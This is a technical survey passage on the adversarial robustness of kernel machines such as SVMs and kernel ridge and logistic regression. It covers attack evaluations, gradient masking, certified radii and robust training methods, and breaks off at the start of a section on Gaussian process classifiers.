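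### Results on greyscale images

These are some of the results for FashionMNIST under PGD, in per cent, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets:

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 86.6 | 73.0 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 88.6 | 66.3 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 88.4 | 69.1 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 86.3 | 50.7 |
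| LeNet | 90.5 | 84.0 | 26.9 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 77.6 | <0.1 |

The comparison of Laplacian ridge regression with LeNet is the best evidence for the paper's conclusion. Their clean accuracies are almost the same, but at 8/255 the kernel machine is ahead by 39 percentage points. Still, every kernel machine in the table is vulnerable. The Gaussian SVM loses 39 points when each pixel changes by at most 3% of the brightness range. The true loss is at least this large, because a weak attack can only overstate a model's robustness.

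On KMNIST the picture is different:

| Model | Clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian logistic regression | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
| Gaussian SVM | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |
| LeNet | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| WideResNet | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | <0.1 |

At 8/255 both networks beat all four kernel machines. The Laplacian machines overtake them only at larger budgets, and the Gaussian SVM is behind LeNet at every budget in the table. The results on QMNIST are similar. At 8/255 WideResNet keeps 98.3% accuracy, Laplacian ridge regression 96.5% and LeNet 96.4%. Yadav and colleagues compare WideResNet only with LeNet, find that WideResNet loses accuracy faster as the budget grows, and infer that the kernel machines' advantage does not come from LeNet's small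 size. The inference holds on FashionMNIST, but on the other two datasets WideResNet is the most robust model in these comparisons at the small budgets where perturbations are hardest to see.

In the paper's most striking result, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at an attack budget of 40/255. Adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%, the adversarially trained fully connected network 20.1% and Gaussian ridge regression 12.5%. (The paper's text gives 16.2% for the Gaussian SVM, but its appendix gives the 3.9% shown in the table above.) The attack budget was two and a half times the 16/255 used to train the networks. It also let the attacker change every pixel by up to 16% of the brightness range, which is more than a faint change. Yadav and colleagues say that kernel machines do not match adversarially trained networks on every dataset and training budget.

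Under $\ell_2$ attacks, Laplacian ridge regression was about as robust as networks trained against an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. Yadav and colleagues also compared models on each of the 45 pairs of classes in a dataset, where the gaps could be even larger. For T-shirts against bags at 20/255, Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 points ahead of the fully connected network.

They then took 388 FashionMNIST test images that all the models classified correctly, and used AutoAttack with bisection to estimate the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that fooled each model. For the median image, fooling logistic regression took a larger perturbation than fooling either adversarially trained network. On 423 KMNIST images the median was nearly twice as large. Since every model starts from a correct answer, this test removes differences in clean accuracy, but it still overestimates the perturbation needed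 when AutoAttack fails to find a nearby decision boundary.

### Photographs and tabular data

The advantage mostly disappears on harder images. Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs against ships. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of the pairs, by up to 4 points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under $\ell_2$ attacks and more robust under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On the ten classes of SVHN, Laplacian ridge regression only matched the fully connected network, and the most robust model was a recursive feature machine.

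The tabular results are mixed. With the largest budget on Bank Marketing, a dataset of customer records, ridge regression kept 85.9% and the fully connected network 64.6%. On Adult, which holds census records, ridge regression kept 40.0% and the network 60.0%. On Phishing, a dataset of website features, ridge regression did worse than the network at the two smaller budgets (31.1% against 42.0%, and 36.8% against 38.1%) and was ahead by less than a point at the largest. Yadav and colleagues count Phishing as a success for kernel machines, but the recursive feature machine was again clearly the best model, so this result doesn't favour fixed kernels. These percentages count only the altered records that still satisfied the constraints, so the models did not face exactly the same test.

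### The effects of loss, penalty and kernel

On KMNIST at 40/255, changing from the square loss to the logistic loss raises the Gaussian kernel's robust accuracy from 12.5% to 73.4%. With the Laplacian kernel, all three losses give between 11.4% and 13.5%. Since only one combination of kernel and loss gives the exceptional result, this suggests that a fixed kernel is not what makes these models robust. The loss may not be the cause either, because the models also differ in how Yadav and colleagues tuned their length scale and regularisation.

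One possible explanation is that the Gaussian logistic model is underfitted. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall off very fast, so stopping early leaves most components of the labels unlearned. The resulting function is very smooth, so it misses fine distinctions between classes but also reacts little to small changes in the input. The clean accuracies are consistent with this: the Gaussian logistic model has the lowest FashionMNIST accuracy in the table above, and on QMNIST it gets 97.5%, against 98.2% for Laplacian ridge regression and 98.9% for LeNet.

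Changing the ridge penalty involves a similar trade-off. Most values made little difference, but on the three greyscale datasets very large penalties improved robustness at high budgets and lowered clean accuracy. On SVHN they gave no consistent benefit. Early stopping or strong weight decay might produce the same trade-off in a network. One could test this by plotting robust accuracy against clean accuracy for every setting in each search, including those for networks, and comparing models at equal clean accuracy.

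Yadav and colleagues studied smoothness using the Matérn family of kernels, which become smoother as the parameter $\nu$ increases. The Laplacian kernel has $\nu = 1/2$, and the Gaussian kernel is the limit as $\nu$ goes to infinity. With the square loss and all other settings fixed, robustness fell as $\nu$ rose on KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN, with no clear pattern on FashionMNIST. With the logistic loss, the order on KMNIST was reversed, and the Gaussian kernel was 61 points ahead of the Laplacian at 40/255. These results therefore show no general rule that smoother kernels are more or less robust.

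Shorter length scales generally made the Laplacian ridge model more robust to strong attacks, often at some cost in clean accuracy. For the Gaussian kernel the pattern was less regular. Part of this gain could be real. When $\sigma$ is very short, the nearest training input dominates the sum of kernel values, and the model acts much like a nearest-neighbour classifier. Suppose the nearest training input of the correct class is at distance $a$ and the nearest of any other class at distance $b > a$. A perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $r$ can raise the first distance to at most $a + r$ and lower the second to no less than $b - r$, so the nearest neighbour keeps the correct class as long as

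$$r < \frac{b-a}{2}.$$

But short length scales also make gradients vanish, which can produce the same curve without any real robustness. On ten-class MNIST, plain gradient descent fooled the SVM on about 92% of images at $\sigma = 3.2$ but only 24% at $\sigma = 1$, a rate that Han and Rubinstein found misleading. The search for the logistic models covers $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 4, which includes both values.

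One worrying SVHN model is a Gaussian kernel machine with $\sigma = 0.05$, which has a clean accuracy of 62.6% and keeps 34.4% at 8/255. An SVHN image has 3,072 coordinates, so if the kernel receives pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every coordinate by 8/255 moves the image by $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.7$, or 35 length scales. At that distance the kernel falls from 1 to about $10^{-263}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient could easily fail.

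### Random features and a case of masking

A random features model replaces the kernel with an average over $m$ random features:

$$f(x) = \langle \theta, \phi(x) \rangle, \qquad \phi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\, \varsigma(Wx).$$

Here $\varsigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the rows of $W$ are random draws from a distribution that depends on the kernel. Training adjusts only $\theta$. As $m$ grows, $\langle \phi(x), \phi(z) \rangle$ approaches $K(x,z)$.

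Yadav and colleagues varied $m$ from 10,000 to 60,000. With the Gaussian kernel, clean and robust accuracy both rose steadily as $m$ increased. A plausible reason is that having few features approximates the kernel badly, and the errors add random variation to the score that an attacker can use. With 50,000 features and the cross-entropy loss, the model reached 89.7% clean accuracy on FashionMNIST and 42.9% robust accuracy at 8/255. That is better than LeNet but worse than every full kernel machine in the first table.

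With the Laplacian kernel, PGD gave badly wrong answers. These are the results for 50,000 features and the cross-entropy loss on KMNIST, where clean accuracy was 89.4%:

| Budget | Robust accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 87.2 | 77.1 |
| 8/255 | 84.6 | 30.1 |
| 20/255 | 81.1 | 8.6 |
| 40/255 | 71.2 | 8.1 |

Yadav and colleagues attribute the exact gradient's unreliability to the distribution of the random frequencies. For the Laplacian kernel this is a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails produce some very large values. A feature with a very high frequency has a steep slope that changes sign after a tiny step, so the exact gradient is a poor predictor of how the score will change over a larger one. SPSA smooths out these oscillations by estimating the slope from the scores at two separate points. Under both PGD and SPSA, robustness rose with the number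 of features for the cross-entropy loss but varied erratically for the square loss.

On the same dataset and at the same budget, this model scores 71.2% under PGD and the Gaussian logistic model scores 73.4%. The 71.2% does not reflect real robustness. The 73.4% may, since the Gaussian kernel machine has no random ripples, but a high score under PGD is not enough to show that it does.

### Does SPSA rule out masking elsewhere?

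For all the other models, SPSA found fewer adversarial examples than PGD, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that there was no masking. This argument holds only if SPSA is strong enough to reveal when PGD fails. On KMNIST at 40/255, SPSA left the Gaussian SVM with 58.9% accuracy, although the model's true robust accuracy is at most 3.9%. If masking had kept PGD from lowering accuracy below 50%, SPSA would still have looked weaker, and the check would have missed the masking.

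Part of the problem is the number of random draws. Yadav and colleagues averaged 16 per gradient estimate, or 32 for logistic regression. With $m$ draws of random signs in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (d-1)/m}}.$$

For 784 pixels this gives a cosine of 0.14 with 16 draws and 0.20 with 32. Repeated steps average out some of the error, but each one goes mostly in a random direction. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used 8,192 draws in its check for masking, which would raise the cosine to 0.96 on a 784-pixel image. In that check, a network kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, close enough for the comparison to be meaningful. But even a large amount of computation may not be enough for SPSA to match PGD. In *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger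 Adversarial Attacks* (2020), it failed to do so with 400 times the budget.

The distance between the two probes also matters. For every budget from 1/255 upwards, SPSA changed each pixel by 0.001, which moves a 28 by 28 image by 0.028 in $\ell_2$ distance, a small fraction of even the shortest length scale in the logistic search. Probes this close together can detect fine ripples like those of the Laplacian random features. But if the score is flat over a whole length scale, the difference between the probes is as uninformative as the gradient.

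SPSA used the same cross-entropy loss as the other attacks, so it could not reveal a problem with that loss. The SPSA results for Gaussian logistic regression cover FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, the dataset that the 73.4% comes from.

### The authors' defence

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks developed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this is unlikely, because the loss of a kernel machine should be a smooth function of the input, and gradient attacks work well on smooth functions. They also ran two white-box attacks and a black-box attack, and the black-box attack revealed the masking in the Laplacian random features models. They defend the simple datasets by saying that these are the tasks on which kernel machines are competitive and make sense as a lightweight alternative. They offer no theoretical guarantee.

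The argument from smoothness is weaker than it sounds, because smooth functions can be nearly flat. A Gaussian kernel machine is infinitely differentiable at any length scale, yet gradient descent still fails to find the boundary in the two-point example when $\sigma$ is short. Yadav and colleagues suggest that kernel machines may be robust because an attacker has to climb out of a flatter loss landscape, but a flat landscape could equally well make attacks fail on a machine that isn't robust.

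Researchers have made such a mistake before. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, retested several defences for neural networks with stronger attacks. One defence's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 75% to 0%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, conclude more generally that standard attacks with default settings are not enough, because their designers tuned them against existing models. An evaluator should ask how the particular model might make an attack fail, then design an attack that avoids the problem.

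### Attacks that would settle the question

Raising the budget to 128/255 would test PGD with very little compute. The attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, which the model must always classify the same way, so true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. If Gaussian logistic regression keeps much more than that under PGD, PGD is failing. Yadav and colleagues stopped at 55/255. Passing this test would not prove that PGD works at smaller budgets.

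The loss is also easy to change. Uesato and colleagues used the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score, which is easier to optimise than cross-entropy because scores behave more linearly than probabilities. This margin may not be enough for a narrow Gaussian kernel. Han and Rubinstein argue that lowering the difference between two scores can fail for the same reason as plain descent. Their objection also applies to cross-entropy, which depends only on such differences. Their quotient attack is the obvious alternative wherever both scores are positive.

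Decision-based attacks use only the model's predicted class, not its gradients or scores, so a flat score makes no difference to them. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from a heavily altered input that the model already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping it misclassified. On an MNIST network with masked gradients, the fast gradient sign method failed completely, but the Boundary Attack needed perturbations only slightly larger than on an ordinary network.

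A faster option is to use the attacks that Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) developed in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. These start at a misclassified input and use gradients to follow the decision boundary towards the original input. The starting point can be a test image of another class. Such attacks should suit kernel machines, whose gradients can be far larger at the boundary than at a test image.

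All of these attacks can still miss adversarial examples, but on small models an exact search will find one if it exists. For a two-class Gaussian kernel machine, the search starts with the box of all inputs that an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reach. Over the box, each kernel value $K(x, x_i)$ lies between its values at the points farthest from and nearest to $x_i$. Adding up the worst case for each term gives a lower bound on the score of the correct class. If the bound is positive, the box contains no adversarial example. If not, the search splits the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half, until every piece is safe or one contains an error. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates, so this won't work on 784 pixels. But it is feasible for images compressed to a handful of coordinates, and running PGD on the same models would show how much PGD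 overestimates robustness at each length scale.

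## Certified margins and robust training for kernel classifiers

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a certain distance of an input changes the predicted class. It gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. The simplest certificate for a kernel machine takes very little computation, because the RKHS norm limits how much the score can change.

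### A certified radius from the norm

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation changes the score by at most $\|f\|$ times the distance it moves the input's feature vector. To flip the sign of the score, an attacker must therefore move the feature vector by at least $m = |f(x)|/\|f\|$.

With a Gaussian kernel, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $r$ moves the feature vector by $\sqrt{2-2e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}}$, which is at most $r/\sigma$. The distance to the boundary is therefore at least

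$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2}{2-m^2}} \;\ge\; \sigma\,\frac{|f(x)|}{\|f\|}.$$

The left side uses the exact feature distance, and the right side uses the simpler bound. If an SVM has a constant offset, the offset is included in the score but not in the norm, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. With several classes, one applies the bound to the difference between the top score and each other score and keeps the smallest radius.

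The Laplacian kernel gives a much weaker result. Its squared feature distance is $2-2e^{-r/\sigma}$, which is about $2r/\sigma$ for small $r$, so the score can change in proportion to the square root of $r$. The certified radius is therefore only about $\sigma m^2/2$. At $m = 0.1$, the certified radius is $0.1\sigma$ for the Gaussian kernel and $0.005\sigma$ for the Laplacian kernel.

This doesn't mean that Laplacian machines are twenty times easier to fool, because the square-root bound allows for the steepest function of a given norm, and a trained machine may be far from that. Each term $\alpha_i K(x,x_i)$ in the machine's score has a slope of at most $|\alpha_i|/\sigma$, so the score changes by at most $r\sum_i|\alpha_i|/\sigma$. This bound is linear in $r$, though the sum may be very large. Under attack, Yadav and colleagues' square-loss models mostly became less robust as the kernel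 became smoother, the opposite of what the norm certificates would suggest.

### Why the radius is so small

In the two-point example with training points at $+1$ and $-1$, the squared norm is $2-2e^{-2/\sigma^2}$, twice the score at $x = 1$. The true distance from $x = 1$ to the decision boundary is 1 for every $\sigma$. The certified radius there is 0.66 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.14 at $\sigma = 0.2$, or 0.70 and 0.15 if computed with the exact feature distance. At $\sigma = 3$, where the score is almost a straight line between the two points, the certified radius is 0.95.

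Some of the loss at short length scales is unavoidable with this method. The score at any input is at most $\|f\|$, so $m$ is at most 1 and the radius cannot exceed $1.18\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a Gaussian machine's certified radius is at most 0.24, however far apart the classes are.

The norm also depends on the function's values everywhere, including places the attacker can't reach. Suppose we add 99 copies of the two-point example, all very far from the first and from each other. The boundary near $x = 1$ stays where it was, but the norm grows tenfold and the certified radius at $\sigma = 1$ falls from 0.66 to 0.066.

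Similarly, a narrow Gaussian kernel that fits every training label gives a small certified radius. If the training inputs are many length scales apart, the kernel matrix is close to the identity and the classifier's norm is about $\sqrt{n}$. With 60,000 training images, the certified radius at a training image is about $\sigma/245$. At $\sigma = 1$ this is an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.004, whereas a perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 can have an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.88.

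### Local bounds on the gradient

One remedy is to ask how steep the function is near the input. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove that the predicted class $c$ cannot change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|_2\le R}\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)\|_2}\right\}.$$

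The proof integrates the slope of the difference between two scores along the straight line from $x$ to the perturbed input. The difference changes by at most the length of this line times the largest gradient norm in the ball. A larger ball allows a larger certified radius but may contain steeper gradients, so one searches for the best ball radius $R$. For linear classifiers, the gradient is constant and the result is exact.

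The difficulty lies in finding the steepest gradient. For a kernel machine, the squared length of the gradient is a double sum over pairs of training inputs, and Hein and Andriushchenko bound each pair separately over the ball. The worst point for one pair may be far from the worst point for another, so the total can be much larger than the gradient at any single point. They call this "quite pessimistic". The two-point example is small enough to calculate both versions:

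| Certified radius at $x = 1$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Norm, simple bound | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Norm, exact feature distance | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Local gradient, true maximum | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Local gradient, pair by pair | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| True distance | 1 | 1 |

At $\sigma = 1$, bounding the pairs separately loses more than the local approach gains. The 60,000 training images form 3.6 billion ordered pairs. Hein and Andriushchenko calculated the guarantees for their kernel machines only at the best hyperparameters because of the computation required.

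They also proposed training with a cross-Lipschitz penalty to improve the guarantee. The penalty sums the squared lengths of $\nabla f_l(x_i)-\nabla f_m(x_i)$ over all pairs of classes and all training inputs. They argue that the usual RKHS norm also penalises higher derivatives, which don't matter for robustness. On MNIST, replacing the norm with this penalty in Gaussian kernel logistic regression lowered the test error and increased the size of the perturbation their attack needed.

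In most of the attacked images that Hein and Andriushchenko show, the kernel machines' predictions changed only after the digit had changed enough to make the new label reasonable, whereas small neural networks misclassified digits that were still clearly recognisable. Yet the kernel machines had smaller certified radii than the networks, which Hein and Andriushchenko think is most likely due to the loose bound. The attack could also have exaggerated the kernel machines' robustness, because it relied on a linear approximation at the test image and the kernels were narrow, with length scales between about 0.35 and 1 times the average distance from a training image to its 40 nearest neighbours.

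### Bounding the score over a whole box

In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Ranzato and Zanella (2019) present SAVer, a tool that bounds the score without using gradients. Like the exact search for small models, it bounds the score over the whole box of inputs that an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reach, but it does not split the box. It uses abstract interpretation, in which each step of the calculation returns a range that is certain to contain every possible result.

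The simplest version tracks each quantity as an interval and ignores the dependence between quantities that share a pixel. If $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1, interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ between $-2$ and 2. In a kernel machine every pixel appears once for each support vector, so these overestimates add up. SAVer therefore also writes each pixel as its central value plus a multiple of its own variable $\epsilon_i$, which ranges from $-1$ to 1. Sums of these affine forms are exact, so $x - x$ comes out as 0. For squares and exponentials, SAVer uses a linear approximation and collects the worst-case errors in one extra term.

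Ranzato and Zanella illustrate the gain with a degree-2 polynomial SVM that has four support vectors. Over the box that extends 1 in each direction from the point $(5, 1)$, intervals put the score between $-9.2$ and 12.7, which is inconclusive. The affine calculation gives

$$1.635 - 0.681\,\epsilon_1 + 0.001\,\epsilon_2 + 0.753\,\epsilon_r,$$

which is always at least 0.2, so the SVM is robust on this box. On other functions intervals can give the better bound at one end, so SAVer computes both ranges and keeps their overlap.

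SAVer loses more precision when there are more than two classes. The SVMs use one classifier for each pair of classes, and the class with the most votes wins. Class 1 might win everywhere in the box, losing one vote to class 4 at some points and one to class 5 at others. Because SAVer examines each pair separately, it has to allow for both losses at the same point, and it may fail to confirm that the winner never changes.

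Even so, the certified rates on MNIST were high. These are the percentages of images that the verifiers could certify, out of the first 100 test images:

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | RBF SVM | Degree-9 polynomial SVM | Adversarially trained network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 100 | 98.9 | 98 | 95 |
| 0.020 | 100 | 97.8 | 95 | 50 |
| 0.030 | 100 | 96.7 | 80 | 10 |

The SVM percentages seem to exclude misclassified images, as in Ranzato and Zanella's other tests, since 96.7% of 100 images is not a whole number. A budget of 0.030 is just under 8/255. Gradient masking cannot explain the RBF SVM's apparent robustness on these images, because no attack within that budget can succeed. The sample is small and the digits are easy, but this is the best evidence so far that a fixed-kernel machine can resist perturbations of this size.

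Ranzato and Zanella's comparison is weaker evidence that SVMs are more robust than networks. The network figures come from a different verifier, DeepPoly, and Ranzato and Zanella read them off published charts. DeepPoly failed to certify 90% of the images for the ordinary network, but an attacker couldn't necessarily fool the network on all of them. On the very similar QMNIST digits, Yadav and colleagues' WideResNet kept nearly all its accuracy under attack at about this budget.

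Ranzato and Zanella also found that SAVer certified fewer images as the training set grew, which they attribute to overfitting. The same caution applies here, because a larger training set usually means more support vectors, and so more approximation errors that add up in SAVer's analysis. Attacking the same SVMs would help to separate the two explanations. If robust accuracy under a strong attack did not also fall as the training set grew, SAVer's approximation errors would be the likelier cause.

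*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) rewrites an RBF SVM as a neural network with two hidden layers. The first squares the difference between each pixel and the same pixel of each support vector, and the second turns the sums of these squares into kernel values. The method then drops the requirement that the layers agree exactly and instead adds each disagreement to the score, weighted by a multiplier. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the score, so the method can search for multipliers that raise the bound and stop as soon as it is positive. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, it certified the same share of images as SAVer for linear kernels and a larger share for nonlinear ones.

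### Regularisation as robust training

Certificates apply to a trained model, but one can also train a model to resist perturbations. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2009) that the ordinary norm penalty in an SVM already does this in a certain sense.

Suppose an adversary can shift the feature vector of each training input by some $d_i$, and the lengths of all these shifts may add up to at most $c$. A shift of length $\|d_i\|$ raises the hinge loss on that input by at most $\|d_i\|\,\|f\|$, so the total loss rises by at most $c\|f\|$. The adversary can achieve exactly this rise by spending the whole budget on one input whose hinge loss is not in the flat part. Such an input always exists if no function in the RKHS separates the two classes. Then

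$$\max_{\sum_i\|d_i\|\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \max\bigl(0,\,1-y_i\langle f,\Phi(x_i)+d_i\rangle\bigr) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^n\max\bigl(0,\,1-y_if(x_i)\bigr) + c\,\|f\|.$$

The right-hand side is the SVM objective with an unsquared norm, and for a suitable penalty strength it has the same solution as the usual squared version.

With a Gaussian kernel, an input perturbation of length $r$ shifts the feature vector by at most $r/\sigma$, so the adversary can choose any input perturbations whose lengths add up to at most $\sigma c$. But this total is shared among all the training inputs, whereas a test-time attacker has a separate budget for each image. To cover feature shifts of 0.1 on each of 60,000 images, $c$ would have to be 6,000. The zero function has a loss of 60,000, so the best function could then have a norm of at most 10. Even with a large $c$, the theorem limits the loss only on perturbed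 training inputs, so a guarantee for a new input still has to come from its score and the function's norm.

In *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020) extend the connection beyond SVMs. They consider an adversary that can shift the whole data distribution, subject to a limit on transport cost, and prove an equality linking robustness against this adversary to a penalty on the model's steepness. They also give ways to control this steepness in kernel classifiers.

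### Perturbing the features of each input

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, give the adversary a separate budget $\delta$ for every training input. They work on regression with the square loss. The worst shift of the feature vector pushes the prediction further from the label by $\delta\|f\|$, so the inner maximisation has a closed form:

$$\max_{\|d\|\le\delta}\bigl(y-\langle f,\Phi(x)+d\rangle\bigr)^2 = \bigl(|y-f(x)|+\delta\|f\|\bigr)^2.$$

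Adversarial training normally searches for the worst perturbation at every step. Here the objective is convex, and Ribeiro and colleagues minimise it by solving a series of kernel ridge regressions, reweighting the training inputs each time.

Multiplying out the square gives the ridge terms plus $2\delta\|f\|\,|y-f(x)|$. This extra term penalizes the norm more when the errors are larger, so noisy data automatically lead to a smoother function. Ribeiro and colleagues prove error bounds that support setting $\delta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ without knowing the noise level. Ordinary ridge regression requires a penalty based on the ratio of noise to signal to get a similar bound.

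This training also covers input perturbations that move the feature vector by at most $\delta$. For the Gaussian kernel, these are all perturbations of $\ell_2$ length up to

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2}{2-\delta^2}}\,,$$

or about $\sigma\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. (Ribeiro and colleagues print $\delta$ in place of $\delta^2$, which doesn't match their own definition of feature distance. At $\delta = 0.01$ their formula gives a radius of $0.1\sigma$ instead of $0.01\sigma$.) For the Laplacian kernel the radius is only about $\sigma\delta^2/2$. Within it, the training objective is an upper bound on the worst squared error at each training input.

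Most feature shifts, however, don't correspond to any change in the input. With a Gaussian kernel, the feature vectors of real inputs all have length 1 and so lie on a sphere, but the adversary can also move them off it. Training therefore guards against many attacks that nobody could carry out, which may reduce the model's accuracy.

On Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish, the models had the following $R^2$ scores. A score of 1 is perfect, and always predicting the mean gives 0.

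| Training | No attack | $\ell_2$ budget 0.1 | $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, tuned by cross-validation | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, $\delta \propto 1/\sqrt{n}$ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature perturbations, $\delta = 0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbations, $\delta = 0.1$ | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbations, $\ell_2$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
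| Input perturbations, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training on feature perturbations gave better results under attack than training on the kind of input perturbation used in the test. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-perturbation objective is easier to optimise. This seems likely, given that input-space training barely improved on ridge regression. A comparison with more heavily penalised ridge regression would also be useful, because cross-validation chose the ridge penalty for accuracy on clean data, and a larger penalty might have produced much of the same robustness.

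### Penalising the gradient at each input

Yadav and colleagues object that a ball in feature space is often too conservative, and they train a kernel classifier against perturbations of the input itself. The problem they start from is

$$\min_f\ \sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \ell_i\bigl(f(x_i+\delta_i)\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss with label $y_i$. The usual representer theorem doesn't apply here. Its proof discards a part of $f$ that is zero at every training input, but this part need not be zero at $x_i+\delta_i$, so removing it could change the loss. The best function may therefore not be a weighted sum of kernel values at the training inputs.

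For a small budget, Yadav and colleagues replace the inner maximum by a linear approximation. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget and with the logistic loss, whose slope is at most 1, they arrive at

$$\min_f\ \sum_{i=1}^n \Bigl[\ell_i(f(x_i))+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1\Bigr]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|^2.$$

Now the loss depends only on the values and gradients of $f$ at the training inputs. In an RKHS with a smooth enough kernel, each partial derivative of $f$ at $x_i$ is also an inner product, this time between $f$ and a derivative of the kernel. The old proof then works again if one keeps these derivatives along with the functions $K(\cdot, x_i)$. For the Gaussian kernel the solution has the form

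$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\left(\alpha_i+\frac{\beta_i^\top(x-x_i)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

An ordinary Gaussian term is flat at its own centre, so it can't correct a slope that the other training inputs cause there. The new term is zero at $x_i$ but has slope $\beta_i/\sigma^2$, so it can cancel that slope without changing the score at $x_i$. (Hein and Andriushchenko also penalised gradients at the training inputs but kept the usual form, so they may have missed the best function for their objective.)

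With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the extra terms increase the number of coefficients in a two-class model from 60,000 to 47 million. For ten classes, the full form would need 471 million. Yadav and colleagues prove that about 48 million are enough, but the restricted form makes the optimization problem non-convex. The method also excludes the Laplacian kernel, which has no derivative at its peak.

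In the two-class case, training alternates between adversary and model updates. For each image in a small batch, the adversary keeps a perturbation $\delta_i$, moves it along the current gradient of the score and clips each coordinate to the budget. The model update corrects $\alpha_i$ according to the prediction error and subtracts a multiple of $\delta_i$ from $\beta_i$, which reduces the slope that the adversary is exploiting.

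None of this certifies the finished model, because the linear approximation ignores curvature. Yadav and colleagues note that the error vanishes for small $\varepsilon$. For the Gaussian kernel one can also say how large it could be, since the second derivative of $f$ in any direction is at most $\sqrt{3}\,\|f\|/\sigma^2$. A perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $r$ therefore changes the score by at most

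$$r\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2+\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\,\frac{\|f\|\,r^2}{\sigma^2},$$

and the class cannot change while this is below $|f(x)|$. In the two-point example this certifies 0.76 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.18 at $\sigma = 0.2$, better than the norm alone in both cases. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on a 784-pixel image, the curvature term is at most $0.04\|f\|$ at $\sigma = 4$. At $\sigma = 0.5$ it is $2.7\|f\|$, which is useless because no two scores can differ by more than $1.42\|f\|$. A small gradient at the input therefore guarantees something only when the length scale is long enough or the norm small enough.

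In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, the adversarially trained Gaussian classifier took larger perturbations to fool than any other model they compared image by image, including the adversarially trained networks, but it had the lowest clean accuracy on FashionMNIST. AutoAttack found these perturbations by following gradients. The training penalty makes gradients small around the training images whether or not the decision boundary moves further away, so this classifier is more prone to gradient masking than the ordinary kernel machines.

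## Gaussian process classifiers: attacks, uncertainty and guarantees

A Gaussian process gives a variance that rises away from the training data, whereas a kernel machine's score does not indicate whether an input is unusual. If adversarial examples also lie away from the training data, the variance might help detect them.

### From a latent function to a class probability

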